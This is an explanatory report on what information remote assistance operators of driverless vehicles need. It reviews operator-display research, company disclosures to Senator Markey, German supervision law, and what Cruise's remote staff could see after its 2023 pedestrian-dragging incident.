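The list is not much faster than either replay here, so the choice depends more on what an operator could miss with each. A viewer can overlook something in a replay, especially at double speed, and video does not show why the software stopped the car. The list contains only what the software detected and selected to report. If the software had reacted to an object that wasn't there, the list would record it as real, while the video would show an empty road.

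While the operator watches a replay, the street keeps changing. To get from *T* seconds ago to the present at *s* times normal speed takes:

catch-up time = *T* / (*s* − 1)

A double-speed replay that starts ten seconds back takes ten seconds to catch up with the live picture, because another ten seconds pass while it plays. At normal speed, the operator never catches up and has to jump to the live picture, skipping whatever happened during the replay. Showing the live picture beside the replay would help, although the operator can look closely at only one of them at a time.

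The list's advantage grows as the period gets longer. Two minutes of video takes a minute to watch at double speed, but if only three important things happened, the list still takes six seconds to read. Some causes occur too early for any practical replay to include. The cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost all its engines in a storm off Norway in March 2019 and nearly ran aground. Porathe recounts that its generators had raised 18 low-oil alarms between five and nine that morning, each clearing within seconds. The final shutdowns began at 13:45. A replay of the last minute would have shown the generators failing, but a line reading "18 low-oil alarms this morning" would have pointed towards the reason.

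A display could combine the two by attaching a short clip to each line of the list. The operator could read the list in six seconds, then watch the man walk behind the truck for two more, and might also see him wave. Playing clips only when the operator asks for them would also limit the effect on staffing. If the operator handles 86 requests an hour and takes 15 seconds on each, as assumed earlier, watching a ten-second replay every time would raise the workload from 36% of the hour to 60%. Watching one for every fifth request would raise it to 41%.

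### Replay for a decision and recordings for an investigation

Companies also record events to investigate them later, which takes more material than a replay for the operator. An operator deciding whether a car should move needs to see the last few seconds immediately, and compressed video from one or two cameras may be enough. An investigator has weeks to study an event and needs the original sensor data, the software's decisions and accurate times for all of it. The investigator also needs to know what was on the operator's screen, including whether the operator opened the replay. Otherwise, the car's own clear recording could make a mistake look careless when the operator had seen only a blurred or frozen picture.

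The recording also has to continue after the event. An operator's replay naturally ends when the car asks for help, but a clip that stops at an impact omits what the car does next, as early clips of a 2023 crash involving a Cruise robotaxi did. After a collision, the operator also needs some evidence of what followed the impact, because moving the car could injure someone underneath it.

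## What remote operators say they need

Several research teams have asked people who work on remote operation what the screen should show. In *Driving from a Distance*, Tener and Lanir (2022) used interviews with practitioners to draw up guidelines for remote-driving displays. *Introducing ROADS* takes three requirements from that work: the display should emphasise the reason for the request, give information about the road, and offer AI suggestions for what to do.

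In the cones example, the display might first give the reason for the request, "unclear lane closure", then show that the road has two lanes in this direction and a 30-mile-per-hour limit, and suggest the left lane. The reason helps the operator know what to look for, and the road information replaces some of what a driver would have noticed on the way. The suggestion could save time but could also bias the operator's judgement towards that lane.

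Tener and Lanir also noted that remote operators lose physical sensations and street sounds, and that delays come from both the network and the time operators need to get their bearings. The Haifa HCI web page for their project, *Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation interfaces*, adds that operators must understand the situation quickly while under heavy mental load and with impaired visibility. Showing operators more information could help with the impaired visibility but add to their mental load. In a follow-up, *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), Tener and Lanir designed and evaluated an interface for sending the vehicle commands instead of steering it.

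### Long lists and short lists

In 2020, Graf and Hussmann conducted 18 interviews, half of them with people who had some experience of remote control. The interviews produced 80 requirements. In a second round, people from industry narrowed these to 20 by grouping and rating them. The 20 include a 360-degree view, the vehicle's position, any faults and the traffic rules that apply.

Some of the 60 items that disappeared were probably near-duplicates, but the drop still suggests that people ask for less when they have to rank their requests. At one second per item, the shorter list of 20 would still take an operator 20 seconds, which is longer than the 15 seconds allowed for a whole request in the earlier staffing example.

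In the HAVOC project, which *Introducing ROADS* summarises, 15 participants monitored ten automated trucks and had to help in five events. In two of them, they drove the truck themselves with a steering wheel, pedals and a computer screen. They felt they lacked the information to control the vehicle properly. They wanted a 360-degree view of its surroundings and were unsure when the automation could take over again.

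The second complaint is more convincing because it is about a specific fact missing from the display, namely when the truck would resume driving. A 360-degree overview is one possible solution to a problem that the summary describes less clearly. The participants may have needed to see a car in the next lane, in which case one side camera would have been enough.

For their thesis *Visualisation and Interaction for Remote Driving* (2022), Flising and Widerstrand worked with Einride, a Swedish company whose electric trucks can drive themselves and accept remote control. They interviewed Einride employees and tested two rounds of prototypes. In the first round, they compared written instructions with icons, among other things. The second prototype had icons prompting the operator's next action, a window showing the truck's status and a live view from its lidar. The thesis ends with six design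 guidelines, which interaction-design students helped to evaluate.

Flising and Widerstrand point out that a driver in a vehicle uses sight, hearing, touch and the sense of balance, while a remote driver relies mostly on sight. They left sound and touch out of their tests, mainly because the chair and controls could not provide physical feedback. The prototype was purely visual, so its ratings can't show how much operators would value hearing a siren.

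### Driving a vehicle and advising one

Much of this research concerns remote driving, so designers should be careful about applying it to remote assistance. A remote driver passing the cones needs to know the truck's speed, the gap on each side and how old the picture is. An operator who only tells the car which lane is open benefits more from knowing why the car stopped, what options it is considering and whether it has accepted the answer.

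Remote drivers and operators who answer short questions both need to see the cones, and both may need a rear view if the vehicle has to reverse. But a remote driver's request for constant all-round video is a weak reason to give it to someone who only answers questions.

Studies also differ in whom they consult. In 2024, Brecht and colleagues had eight experts from the automotive and teleoperation industries evaluate six ways of controlling a vehicle remotely. The experts favoured combining several of them, including planning a path jointly with the car and correcting what the car perceives. *Introducing ROADS* objects that such experts may not be the eventual users, and its own participants had no background in the industry. Using beginners avoids the experts' bias but introduces a different one, because beginners don't know what the work is like after six months.

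### A desk with seven screens

DLR's workplace for remote assistance began as a click-through prototype by Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl in 2021. Schrank and colleagues later built a fuller version and tested it with the 34 people whose handling times appear earlier in this account. The desk had three rows of screens:

- Three monitors at the top showed live video from the vehicle.
- Three in the middle showed the vehicle's technical state and schedule, the list of requests, and a map of the area. The operator could also use the middle row to change the camera set-up or start a voice call to the police, rescue services or other staff.
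- A touchscreen at the bottom showed the vehicle's immediate surroundings and took the operator's answer.

German law requires people in this role to have certain technical qualifications, so the researchers recruited only people with suitable engineering or technician training. Participants were aged 23 to 31, and 62% had experience monitoring technical systems such as aircraft or pumps. Each person explored the desk for five to ten minutes, and then an experimenter took them through every task.

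The simulated shuttle asked for help in three situations. In the first, it had stopped at a puddle because buildings reflected in the water looked like an obstacle, and the operator had to give it permission to continue. In the second, a parked vehicle blocked the lane, so the operator set waypoints around it through the oncoming lane. In the third, the road was closed, and the operator chose one of several alternative routes. The researchers took these situations from a catalogue based on interviews with control-centre staff, observations of their work and video analysis.

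The researchers added a memory task to imitate a busier shift. Participants heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous one (the "1-back" version) or the one before that ("2-back"). They handled every request without the memory task and with each version of it.

| Average over the three requests | No memory task | 1-back | 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete a request after accepting it | 43 s | 41 s | 47 s |
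| Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Mental workload (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

The harder memory task made participants feel less aware of the situation and more heavily loaded. They took about seven seconds longer to complete a request than with the easier task, but were not significantly slower than with no memory task. Practice may explain why there was no significant difference, because participants always did the requests without a memory task first, when they had less experience of the desk. The extra load did not affect how quickly they accepted requests.

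Participants gave the desk an average usability score of 76 out of 100, which falls between "good" and "excellent" on a common interpretation of the scale. Schrank and colleagues take this as a sign that people valued a display free of unnecessary information. That is hard to conclude from this experiment because everyone used the same seven screens. Participants could have liked the desk for its lack of distractions, the amount of information it showed, or its easy-to-use touchscreen.

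The experiment also did not measure whether the extra information led to better decisions. The puddle was always harmless and the system suggested "Give Clearance" alongside the request, so someone who accepted the suggestion without looking at the video would have been fast and correct. To find out whether the screens helped, researchers would need to include some puddles with a real object in the water and compare the results with those from a simpler desk.

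### Guiding cars through road works

In *Introducing ROADS*, 23 people guided simulated cars through road works on a fast three-lane road. They worked on one 27-inch monitor, looking down on the scene from above, and compared three methods:

- With path planning, the software suggested up to three paths and the participant picked one.
- With waypoint guidance, participants clicked points along the road.
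- With trajectory guidance, they drew the path by dragging the mouse.

One to four cars asked for help at once, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through. Each participant tried every method with every number of cars, and so handled 30 requests. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, but otherwise followed any path they were given, even a useless one.

| Average result | Suggested paths | Waypoints | Drawn paths |
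|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0 to 100) | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |

Participants also ranked suggested paths first and drawn paths last, and in this case their performance matched their preferences. They resolved the fewest requests with drawn paths, and the gap widened sharply when four cars needed help. Cars also stayed closer to the middle of the lane when participants chose from suggestions.

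Much of the difference probably came from the number of inputs each method required. At the starting zoom level, getting one car through took at least three inputs with suggested paths, seven with waypoints and ten with drawn paths. Four cars therefore needed at least 12, 28 or 40 inputs. Over 120 seconds, that allows ten seconds per input with suggested paths, about four with waypoints and three with drawn paths. These figures are a rough guide because participants could zoom out and use fewer inputs.

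The experiment also always included a usable path among the suggestions. In a real closure, the software might suggest three paths that all enter the wrong lane, and the operator would have to notice and reject them. *Introducing ROADS* acknowledges this problem and recommends suggested paths as the default, with waypoints when none of them works. This seems sensible, but the experiment does not show whether operators would realise when to switch.

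Participants had a clear overhead picture of a simulated road, with no blurred video or phantom objects. The results are therefore much better evidence about how an operator should enter an answer than about how much information the operator needs before answering.

Lower scores on the study's satisfaction scale are better, according to its results section. On that reading, participants were most satisfied with suggested paths, and less satisfied with two requests at once than with one. The abstract and conclusion need correcting, because the abstract reports lower satisfaction with suggested paths and the conclusion reports the highest satisfaction with two requests at once. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that operators enjoy handling two cars at a time.

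### Complaints of too much information

The truck monitors wanted to see more, but *Introducing ROADS* reports that some people who tried DLR's 2021 prototype found the amount of information overwhelming, and that some thought one monitor would be enough. It describes their desk as having six monitors and a touchscreen. However, Schrank and colleagues, two of whom worked on the prototype, write that it ran on a single screen and that they expanded it to seven afterwards. Because these accounts conflict, it is unclear whether participants objected to the number of screens or to how much was on them.

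The two complaints are compatible, because an operator can have a schedule, a fleet map and a page of technical data in front of them and still be unable to see what is beside the truck. Adding another camera view would leave the clutter in place, so some of the displays need to be replaced instead. *Introducing ROADS* did something like this by putting an overhead view, the reason for the request and a warning about nearby objects on one monitor. It left out the overview map and technical details because its road-works task did not require them.

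Eye tracking in that study gives some idea of what participants used. With several requests open, they spent slightly more than 60% of their viewing time on the main car, around 30% on a second car and only a few percent on the list of requests. The list can still be useful, because an operator needs only a second to see in it that another car is waiting and would have no other way of knowing without it.

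Flising and Widerstrand describe an Einride operator station with large, overlapping screens and views, and argue that these make it harder for operators to stay aware of the situation. They also warn that so much visual information could tire operators and slow their reactions in critical moments.

### Matching the information to the request

An operator checking on a passenger needs different information from one guiding a car past a parked van. The table lists the information that researchers, participants or designers considered necessary for five kinds of request. "Tested" means that an experiment compared performance with and without the item. "Asked for" means that the item came from interviews or participants' comments, which don't show an effect on performance. "Judgement" means that designers included the item, or that it follows from the task, but nobody tested whether people need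 it.

| Request | View of the scene | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked lane | All-round view (asked for) | Reason for the stop (asked for); suggested paths (tested) |
| Object the car cannot identify | Live forward video (judgement) | Reason for the stop (asked for); proposed manoeuvre to approve (judgement) |
| Failed or unclear traffic signal | Video of oncoming and crossing traffic (judgement) | Boxes around road users in fog (tested); traffic rules (asked for) |
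| Passenger problem | Interior camera (asked for) | Voice link to the passenger (judgement); vehicle's position and technical state (judgement) |
| Possible collision | All-round view, including close to the wheels (judgement) | Vehicle faults (asked for); voice link to emergency services (judgement) |

The "tested" entry for a blocked lane comes from *Introducing ROADS*, and the one for traffic signals comes from DLR's left-turn experiment in fog. The request for an interior camera comes from Bogg and Birrell's monitoring study and concerned passengers getting in or out. An ill or frightened passenger is a more serious case, and the camera would also intrude on that passenger's privacy.

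Most interviewees named things they wanted for remote operation in general, so matching each item to a request also involves judgement. For example, Graf and Hussmann's short list includes "vehicle faults" without any link to collisions. That item is in the last row because an operator should know about a damaged wheel or failed brake before allowing the car to move.

There is the least evidence about requests where a mistake could hurt someone. Participants in DLR's workplace test and *Introducing ROADS* dealt with blocked roads and harmless puddles. Neither study had them deal with a sick passenger or decide whether a car had hit a person, situations that are harder to simulate and probably rarer.

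### Why a preference is weak evidence

Operators can report information they looked for and could not find, but not hazards they never noticed. An operator who overlooks a cyclist behind a van may be satisfied with the front camera and ask for nothing more. Another who spots the cyclist just in time may ask for three extra views, even though the front camera was good enough. Without a recording of the street, an interviewer could not tell that both operators had misjudged what they needed.

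Interviewees can also say yes to a rear camera without having to pay for the bandwidth or wait in the queue when handling times go up. Interviewers can reduce this problem by asking people to choose, for example between a rear view and a sharper front view. Graf and Hussmann did something similar in their second round, when they had participants rate the requirements.

Operators sometimes ask for features the system already has. After using the road-works system, one participant in *Introducing ROADS* wanted the cars to be able to reverse at any time, and another wanted the view to jump to the end of the path. The system already allowed both, so the designers needed to make these features easier to find rather than build them again.

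The situation-awareness scores from DLR's workplace study, like those from its fog experiment, are self-ratings, so a person who mistook a real obstacle for a reflection could still report high awareness. The ratings are still useful, because an operator who feels unsure may take longer or ask a colleague.

Preferences still matter for other reasons. A comfortable desk matters to someone who works at it for eight hours, and interviews are the easiest way to find out what problems come up and what a designer has forgotten. To learn whether an item improves decisions, researchers have to remove it and count the wrong answers. At DLR's desk, they could hide the technical-state screen for half of the requests and include a few requests where that screen would show a fault that should keep the shuttle from moving.

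## What deployed services and the law provide

Companies that already run driverless vehicles have had to decide, without waiting for experiments, what their operators see. Waymo has published the most about its choices. For the others, the main public source is the letters that seven companies sent to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. The companies were describing their own systems to a critic who might publish the answers, and outsiders have checked very little of what they wrote.

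### Waymo's questions and tools

A Waymo operator uses live exterior cameras, a 3D drawing and a rewind function to answer a specific question from the car. According to Waymo's explainer, the operator can then affect the car's path by reporting a lane closure, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposing a path for it to consider.

These answers need different amounts of evidence. The front camera may be enough to tell which lane the cones close. To draw a path around the stray cone, the operator also has to judge the gap's width and check for traffic from behind. Different requests open different tools, and Waymo told the senator that operators' accounts give access only to the features they have passed a test for. This should keep irrelevant tools off the screen. But an operator who notices a problem outside the question may have no tool to deal with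 it, and would presumably have to pass the case on.

The most serious cases go to Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States. They handle collisions, talk to riders and the police, arrange towing, and collect photos and sensor logs. Waymo designed the car to pull over after it detects a collision, with or without human confirmation, so what the operator sees does not determine whether it pulls over, even when moving is dangerous.

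Waymo has also built a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained operator can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### How much attention each ride can get

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 operators on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. About half of its operators work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. With 70 operators always on duty, Waymo has about 42 million seconds of operator time a week, or 106 seconds per ride. At 15 seconds per request, operators could answer about seven requests on every ride. This is a very loose upper limit because it assumes that operators are never idle, but it shows that they cannot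 supervise every ride constantly.

Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The company argues that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network, since its American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replies that latency is two-thirds higher for the overseas centres. Both are right about the numbers, but the difference adds only about a fifth of a second per round trip to an average answer that takes "a matter of seconds".

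That average may not describe a typical request. It measures the time from the request to the delivery of advice, so it presumably leaves out the vast majority of requests, which the cars resolve before an operator answers. Operators answer only the requests that the car could not resolve while waiting, which are probably harder than most.

Waymo's figure is good evidence that operators can answer quickly with a rich display if they usually look at several views before answering these harder questions. Waymo has not published how often operators open the 3D drawing or rewind the video, so the quick answers may come mainly from people who looked at one camera. The average would also leave out any time operators spent studying a street if the car drove on before they replied.

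### What the other companies describe

The table combines what the companies wrote about their operators' tools with the latency figures Markey's office collected from them. "Not described" means the company's letter does not describe the display.

| Company | What operators see or hear | What they can send | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Exterior cameras, 3D drawing, rewind | Answers, lane choices, paths | 150 ms (US) or 250 ms (abroad), median |
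| Zoox | What the ADS sees and hears, and what it intends to do | An assessment of the scene or a suggested path | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Exterior cameras and sensors, with situational context and a proposed plan | Approval or a different path | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Driving choices the vehicle proposes; rest of the display not described | Approval or a suggestion | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
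| Nuro | Not described | "Limited, structured input" | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Not described | Information or advice | Not given |
| Tesla | Video, audio and vehicle data | Advice, a new path, short movements, direct control up to 10 mph | Not given |

Operators at Nuro and Aurora may see more than bare alerts, despite the gaps in the table. Markey's letter contained 14 questions, on subjects such as drug testing, driving licences and cybersecurity, but he did not ask specifically what appears on an operator's screen. A company could therefore answer every question without describing its display.

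Only Zoox writes that operators can hear the audio the ADS receives. An operator might notice a siren before the fire engine comes into view, although experiments have not yet shown how much sound helps. Zoox's display also shows the car's planned action. At the cones, an operator could see that the car plans to enter the closed lane and would know which mistake to correct.

In one example from Motional's letter, the operator tells a car in a congested pick-up area to make two lane changes and go around the blockage instead of waiting. The operator needs to see traffic in both lanes to judge this manoeuvre, so side and rear views matter more here than for a question about cones directly ahead.

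The companies differ in what they let operators see or hear inside the vehicle. Waymo's operators presumably need an interior view to check whether a car is occupied or clean. Tesla's riders can ask for help and talk to an operator. Motional does not give its operators cabin video or sound, which protects passengers' privacy best but prevents operators from checking whether a silent passenger is asleep or ill.

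Nuro says its system adapts to network conditions to keep total delay to a few hundred milliseconds. If it does this by lowering picture quality, as such software commonly does, the operator gets a recent but less detailed view. That view is more useful for judging whether a cyclist is about to enter the lane, but a sharper, more delayed picture may be better for reading a temporary road sign.

Tesla's operators have the widest range of actions. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, lock its doors, restart its systems, change its destination and, as a last resort, drive it. Before handing over direct control, the system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition, and the car must be stationary. These checks make sense because a frozen picture is far more dangerous when the operator is steering than when they are choosing a lane. Tesla provided no latency figures, although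 it has the clearest need to do so.

### When the requests change

The right display for a service can change as its software improves. Motional wrote that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual static obstacles, compared with about 6% in 2026. It attributed the fall to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles.

These percentages do not show how the total number of requests changed. Suppose Motional had 90 requests about static obstacles in 2022 for every ten about anything else. If the number of other requests stayed the same, there would now be fewer than one request about static obstacles for every ten others, a fall of about 99%. If other requests became more frequent, requests about static obstacles could have fallen by much less. In either case, if Motional had designed its operators' desk around parked vans in 2022, the desk would now suit only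 a small share of their work.

This is a reason to be careful with older interviews about what operators need, including the requirements Graf and Hussmann collected in 2020. It may also affect staffing. Software improvements will probably remove the easy requests first, so a company could have fewer requests per mile but need longer to handle each one.

Operators' answers can also affect later versions of the software. Motional says path plans reviewed by a person can become "high-confidence training data" for the fleet. If an operator approves a bad plan after seeing only part of the street, the software might learn from that mistake unless another reviewer catches it.

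### What the companies did not disclose

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often operators intervene. His office argues that the public needs the figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo says the raw number of requests is not material because so many of them end without advice. That objection is fair, but Waymo already measures operators on correctness, so it could publish the number of requests they answered and the share they answered wrongly.

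The senator also asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. These answers would be more useful for deciding what operators should see, but the companies provided very few:

- Motional wrote that it had had no such crash or near miss.
- Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential.
- Aurora repeated that its trucks stay in control and act on advice only when they can do so safely.
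- Zoox referred to its public crash reports, which it says would mention any part its operators played.
- Nuro declined to give specifics, citing security, privacy and confidentiality.
- Tesla's letter skipped the question.

Supervisors at the companies review operators' work. Waymo's team leads check samples of past requests and hold monthly coaching sessions, and the company withdraws an operator's certification immediately after a mistake. Tesla audits selected sessions every week. When May Mobility finds a request that an operator could have handled better, it builds a simulation of the event for training. Operators therefore get feedback on more than just the errors that lead to collisions.

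Samples can still miss a lot. If an operator gives one wrong answer in 100 and a supervisor reviews 50 of their answers a month, the chance that the review includes at least one of the mistakes is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

With these invented numbers, an operator would get through most months without hearing about any mistake.

The companies also keep records that could show what an operator knew at the time. Aurora starts recording as soon as an operator opens its remote assistance tools, and links the session to that person. May Mobility records operators' screens throughout their shifts.

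### The German duty to supply evidence

Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909, with amendments up to May 2026), requires that the remote operator be given evidence. The Act calls this operator the Technical Supervisor.

Section 1e applies when a driverless vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as when cones leave no way forward except across a solid line. The vehicle must first enter a minimal risk condition, which under the Act means stopping in the safest place possible and switching on its hazard lights. It must then propose manoeuvres and supply data for judging the situation, so that the supervisor can decide whether to approve one.

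Under Section 1f, the supervisor must assess and approve a manoeuvre the vehicle has signalled, provided that the data allow them to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. If the man in the yellow jacket has walked behind the works truck and no camera shows him, the data may not be good enough for that judgement. If they are not, the supervisor does not have to approve the manoeuvre.

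The Act has a separate provision for vehicles that cannot cope for other reasons, such as cones they cannot interpret. These vehicles need only be able to alert the supervisor in good time and carry out a manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. This provision does not repeat the duty to supply data. But section 1f applies the same conditions to these manoeuvres, so on a plain reading the supervisor still needs enough data to judge the scene.

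The Act does not specify whether the data must include live video, a 3D model or a replay. This lets companies adopt better displays without waiting for parliament, but leaves open how anyone would prove that a display is good enough. Schrank and colleagues designed DLR's seven-screen desk to meet the German requirements, but their experiment did not compare it with a simpler desk, so it could not show how many of the screens are needed to meet them.

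Schrank and colleagues also explain that the supervisor steps in only after the vehicle has stopped itself safely, and that the intervention must not be time-critical. A German supervisor should therefore have time to open another camera or watch the street a little longer. Waymo's cars can keep driving while they wait for an answer. This avoids needless stops, but the scene may change while the operator is looking at it.

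The German rule requires the vehicle to propose manoeuvres, which could anchor the supervisor to the vehicle's suggestion. But section 1e does not fix the order of the information, so a designer could still show the camera picture first.

### Finding out why the vehicle stopped

Germany's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022), which governs the approval and operation of driverless vehicles, adds a duty relevant to replay. Section 14 requires the supervisor to investigate why the vehicle entered the minimal risk condition, and whether it needed to, before ending the condition. The supervisor must also document the result.

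Live cameras may not be enough to investigate why a vehicle stopped, for example if somebody has since removed the cone that made it stop. The section does not require a replay or a stated reason for the stop, but a supervisor with neither would struggle to investigate properly. The ordinance also requires the vehicle's registered keeper, such as the company running the service, to provide computer systems suitable for the supervisor's duties.

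If a stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the ordinance requires someone to remove it immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored driving data. The supervisor of a vehicle stopped on a railway crossing therefore does not have to finish watching a replay before getting it moved.

The Act also requires the keeper to store 13 kinds of data, including the times at which supervisors approved manoeuvres, the latency and bandwidth of the connection, and any commands sent to the vehicle. The Library of Congress (2021), in its summary of the amendment that introduced these rules, gives the evaluation of accidents and near misses as an example of what the data are for.

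That list includes neither camera pictures nor a recording of the supervisor's screen. An investigator could learn that a supervisor approved a manoeuvre at 14:02 over a connection with half a second of latency, but not whether a pedestrian was visible on the screen. The sessions that Aurora and May Mobility record would provide better evidence of that.

### European, American and industry rules

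The November 2023 version of the German Act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, required a vehicle to have an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority. The May 2026 version also accepts a type approval under EU Regulation 2022/1426, or a comparable approval, in place of that permit.

The duty to supply data is worded the same in both versions. The Act lists it among the technical requirements, which apply in addition to the permit or type approval. On that reading, a manufacturer with EU approval still has to give a German supervisor enough data to judge a proposed manoeuvre.

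Markey's office reports that no federal standards govern remote assistance in the United States. Zoox is a partial exception because it operates under a federal exemption granted by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Zoox says the exemption expressly permits its remote assistance and comes with training and reporting requirements.

California regulates remote operators. Zoox says it trains and monitors its operators according to a section of the state's rules for autonomous vehicles, and Nuro says the California Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its operators in the state and adds them to its permits. Training and vetting can keep unsuitable people out of the job, but even an excellent operator cannot identify an object that none of the cameras shows.

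In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme run by an SAE affiliate, released a best practice for remote assistance. Aurora, which says it led the work, told Markey that the document separates advice from driving and leaves the ADS to decide how to carry out a suggestion safely. It also covers training and how to respond to a triggering event.

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance against this best practice. The auditors reviewed training and working practices and spent several days at one of Waymo's centres. They also checked that the operators' work counts as assistance, not remote driving. According to Waymo, they confirmed that its policies and practices follow the AVSC document.

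The audit makes it more likely that Waymo's descriptions of its procedures are accurate, because people from outside the company watched the operators at work. But Waymo does not mention any test of how well operators make decisions with different displays. An auditor can confirm that operators have learned to use the rewind function without checking whether it ever changes their answers.

### Why practice shows feasibility and not benefit

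Waymo sends its remote operators live video, a 3D drawing and recorded footage, and still gets answers within seconds on average. This weakens the objection that so much context would overwhelm the network or the staff. Nobody outside Waymo knows how well the operators would do with less, so its service does not show that they need all of it.

Waymo's safety record also does not show whether its operator display is good. The company told Markey that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Even if that comparison is fair, it reflects the whole service, including the sensors, the driving software and the choice of streets. Operators take no part in most of the driving, so the record could be excellent even with a mediocre display.

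Waymo, Zoox and Motional all show operators the scene, and Zoox and Motional also show what the vehicle plans to do. These similar choices may be weak evidence that operators need this information, because the vehicles already produce most of it in order to drive. Engineers may have put it on the screen because it was available, or because another company had done so, without testing whether it helps operators make better decisions.

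The companies could also misread their own logs. Suppose operators answer easy requests from the front camera and get 1% of them wrong, but replay the video for hard requests and get 4% wrong. A manager comparing the two groups might conclude that replay causes mistakes, even if the operators would have got 8% of the hard requests wrong without it.

A company could test whether the replay reduces wrong answers by hiding it for a random half of its low-risk requests, such as questions about a parked van while the car is stationary. If one in a hundred Waymo rides led to an answered request of this kind, the company would collect about 4,000 answers a week. Detecting a fall in wrong answers from 1% to 0.5% would require roughly 9,300 answers in total, which would take a little over two weeks at best.

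The same method would not work for rare injuries. If one answer in 100,000 led to an injury, a trial would need more than nine million answers to detect that a display halved the risk. That would take about 45 years at 4,000 answers a week. The trial would also hide useful views from some operators, which no company should do when somebody might be in danger.

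## Incidents and what the remote operator could see

Most of the records that would show how well remote operators make decisions are private, but a serious incident can force companies to disclose some of them. Two American cases have produced the most detail. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian at about the time remote staff were connecting to it. In Austin in 2026, an operator gave a stationary robotaxi a wrong answer about a school bus.

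### Cruise in San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., a driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath, but she survived.

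The main source is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with California's utilities regulator. It has a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise also commissioned. The lawyers mainly investigated what the company had told regulators, so they paid less attention to what the remote staff saw. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two documents into one.

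The car came to a stop 1.78 seconds after it hit the woman and began moving again 0.05 seconds later. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, because the lidar sensors detected little more than her raised leg just before the car hit her. The car therefore tried to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop, as it would have after a frontal collision. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. The car finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, when the software treated a difference in wheel speeds as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

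### What reached the remote staff

The car sent two clips to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona that evening, and Cruise retrieved a longer video from the car overnight.

| Video | When it was available | Views and sound | Does it show the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds, low resolution | Within seconds | Four cameras, with sound | Unclear; at most the beginning |
| 14 seconds, medium resolution | 9:32 p.m. | Nine cameras, no sound | No |
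| 45 seconds | 2:14 a.m., but staff got no notification until 6:28 a.m. | Nine cameras, no sound | Yes, in one of the nine views |

Koopman writes that the shortest clip included only the collision, but Luu, in published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, describes it as covering the three seconds immediately after the collision. A three-second clip that began at impact would have included the first stop and about 1.2 seconds of the pullover. Neither Koopman nor Luu identifies the four cameras, which matters because Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible in the wide-angle left camera until the car's final stop.

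Remote staff also had a live connection. Koopman says it began within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the woman, although the picture and sound were apparently slightly delayed. But in a message that Luu quotes, Cruise's chief operating officer said the movement happened "before RA connection", meaning before remote assistance had connected. If he was right, the operators could have learned about the dragging only from recordings or from what they saw afterwards.

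The operators' recollections do not settle this. A Cruise employee interviewed remote staff on 10 and 12 October and took notes. One operator had seen the woman "flung onto hood" and said "you could see and hear the bumps". Another said the car "was already pulling over to the side". The second recollection suggests a live view during the pullover. The bumps in the first may have come from the short clip, because the front wheel ran over the woman only 0.23 seconds after the impact. By the time Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators, Cruise had laid off many of its staff. One operator declined an interview and the other did not reply.

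For *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*, a report in *Fortune*, Mathews (2024) found another witness, an agent who had been working in the control room. The agent said that some people there saw the 14-second clip on Slack or on a colleague's screen, and that nobody from Cruise had ever asked for their account. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but Mathews reports that the investigation could not determine exactly what the remote team saw. A recording of the operators' screens might have answered that question quickly.

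### What the remote staff did

Firefighters and police reached the car within about eight minutes. They used the car's communication system to ask remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. Koopman found no sign that remote staff had contacted the emergency services before that. A bystander had made the emergency call.

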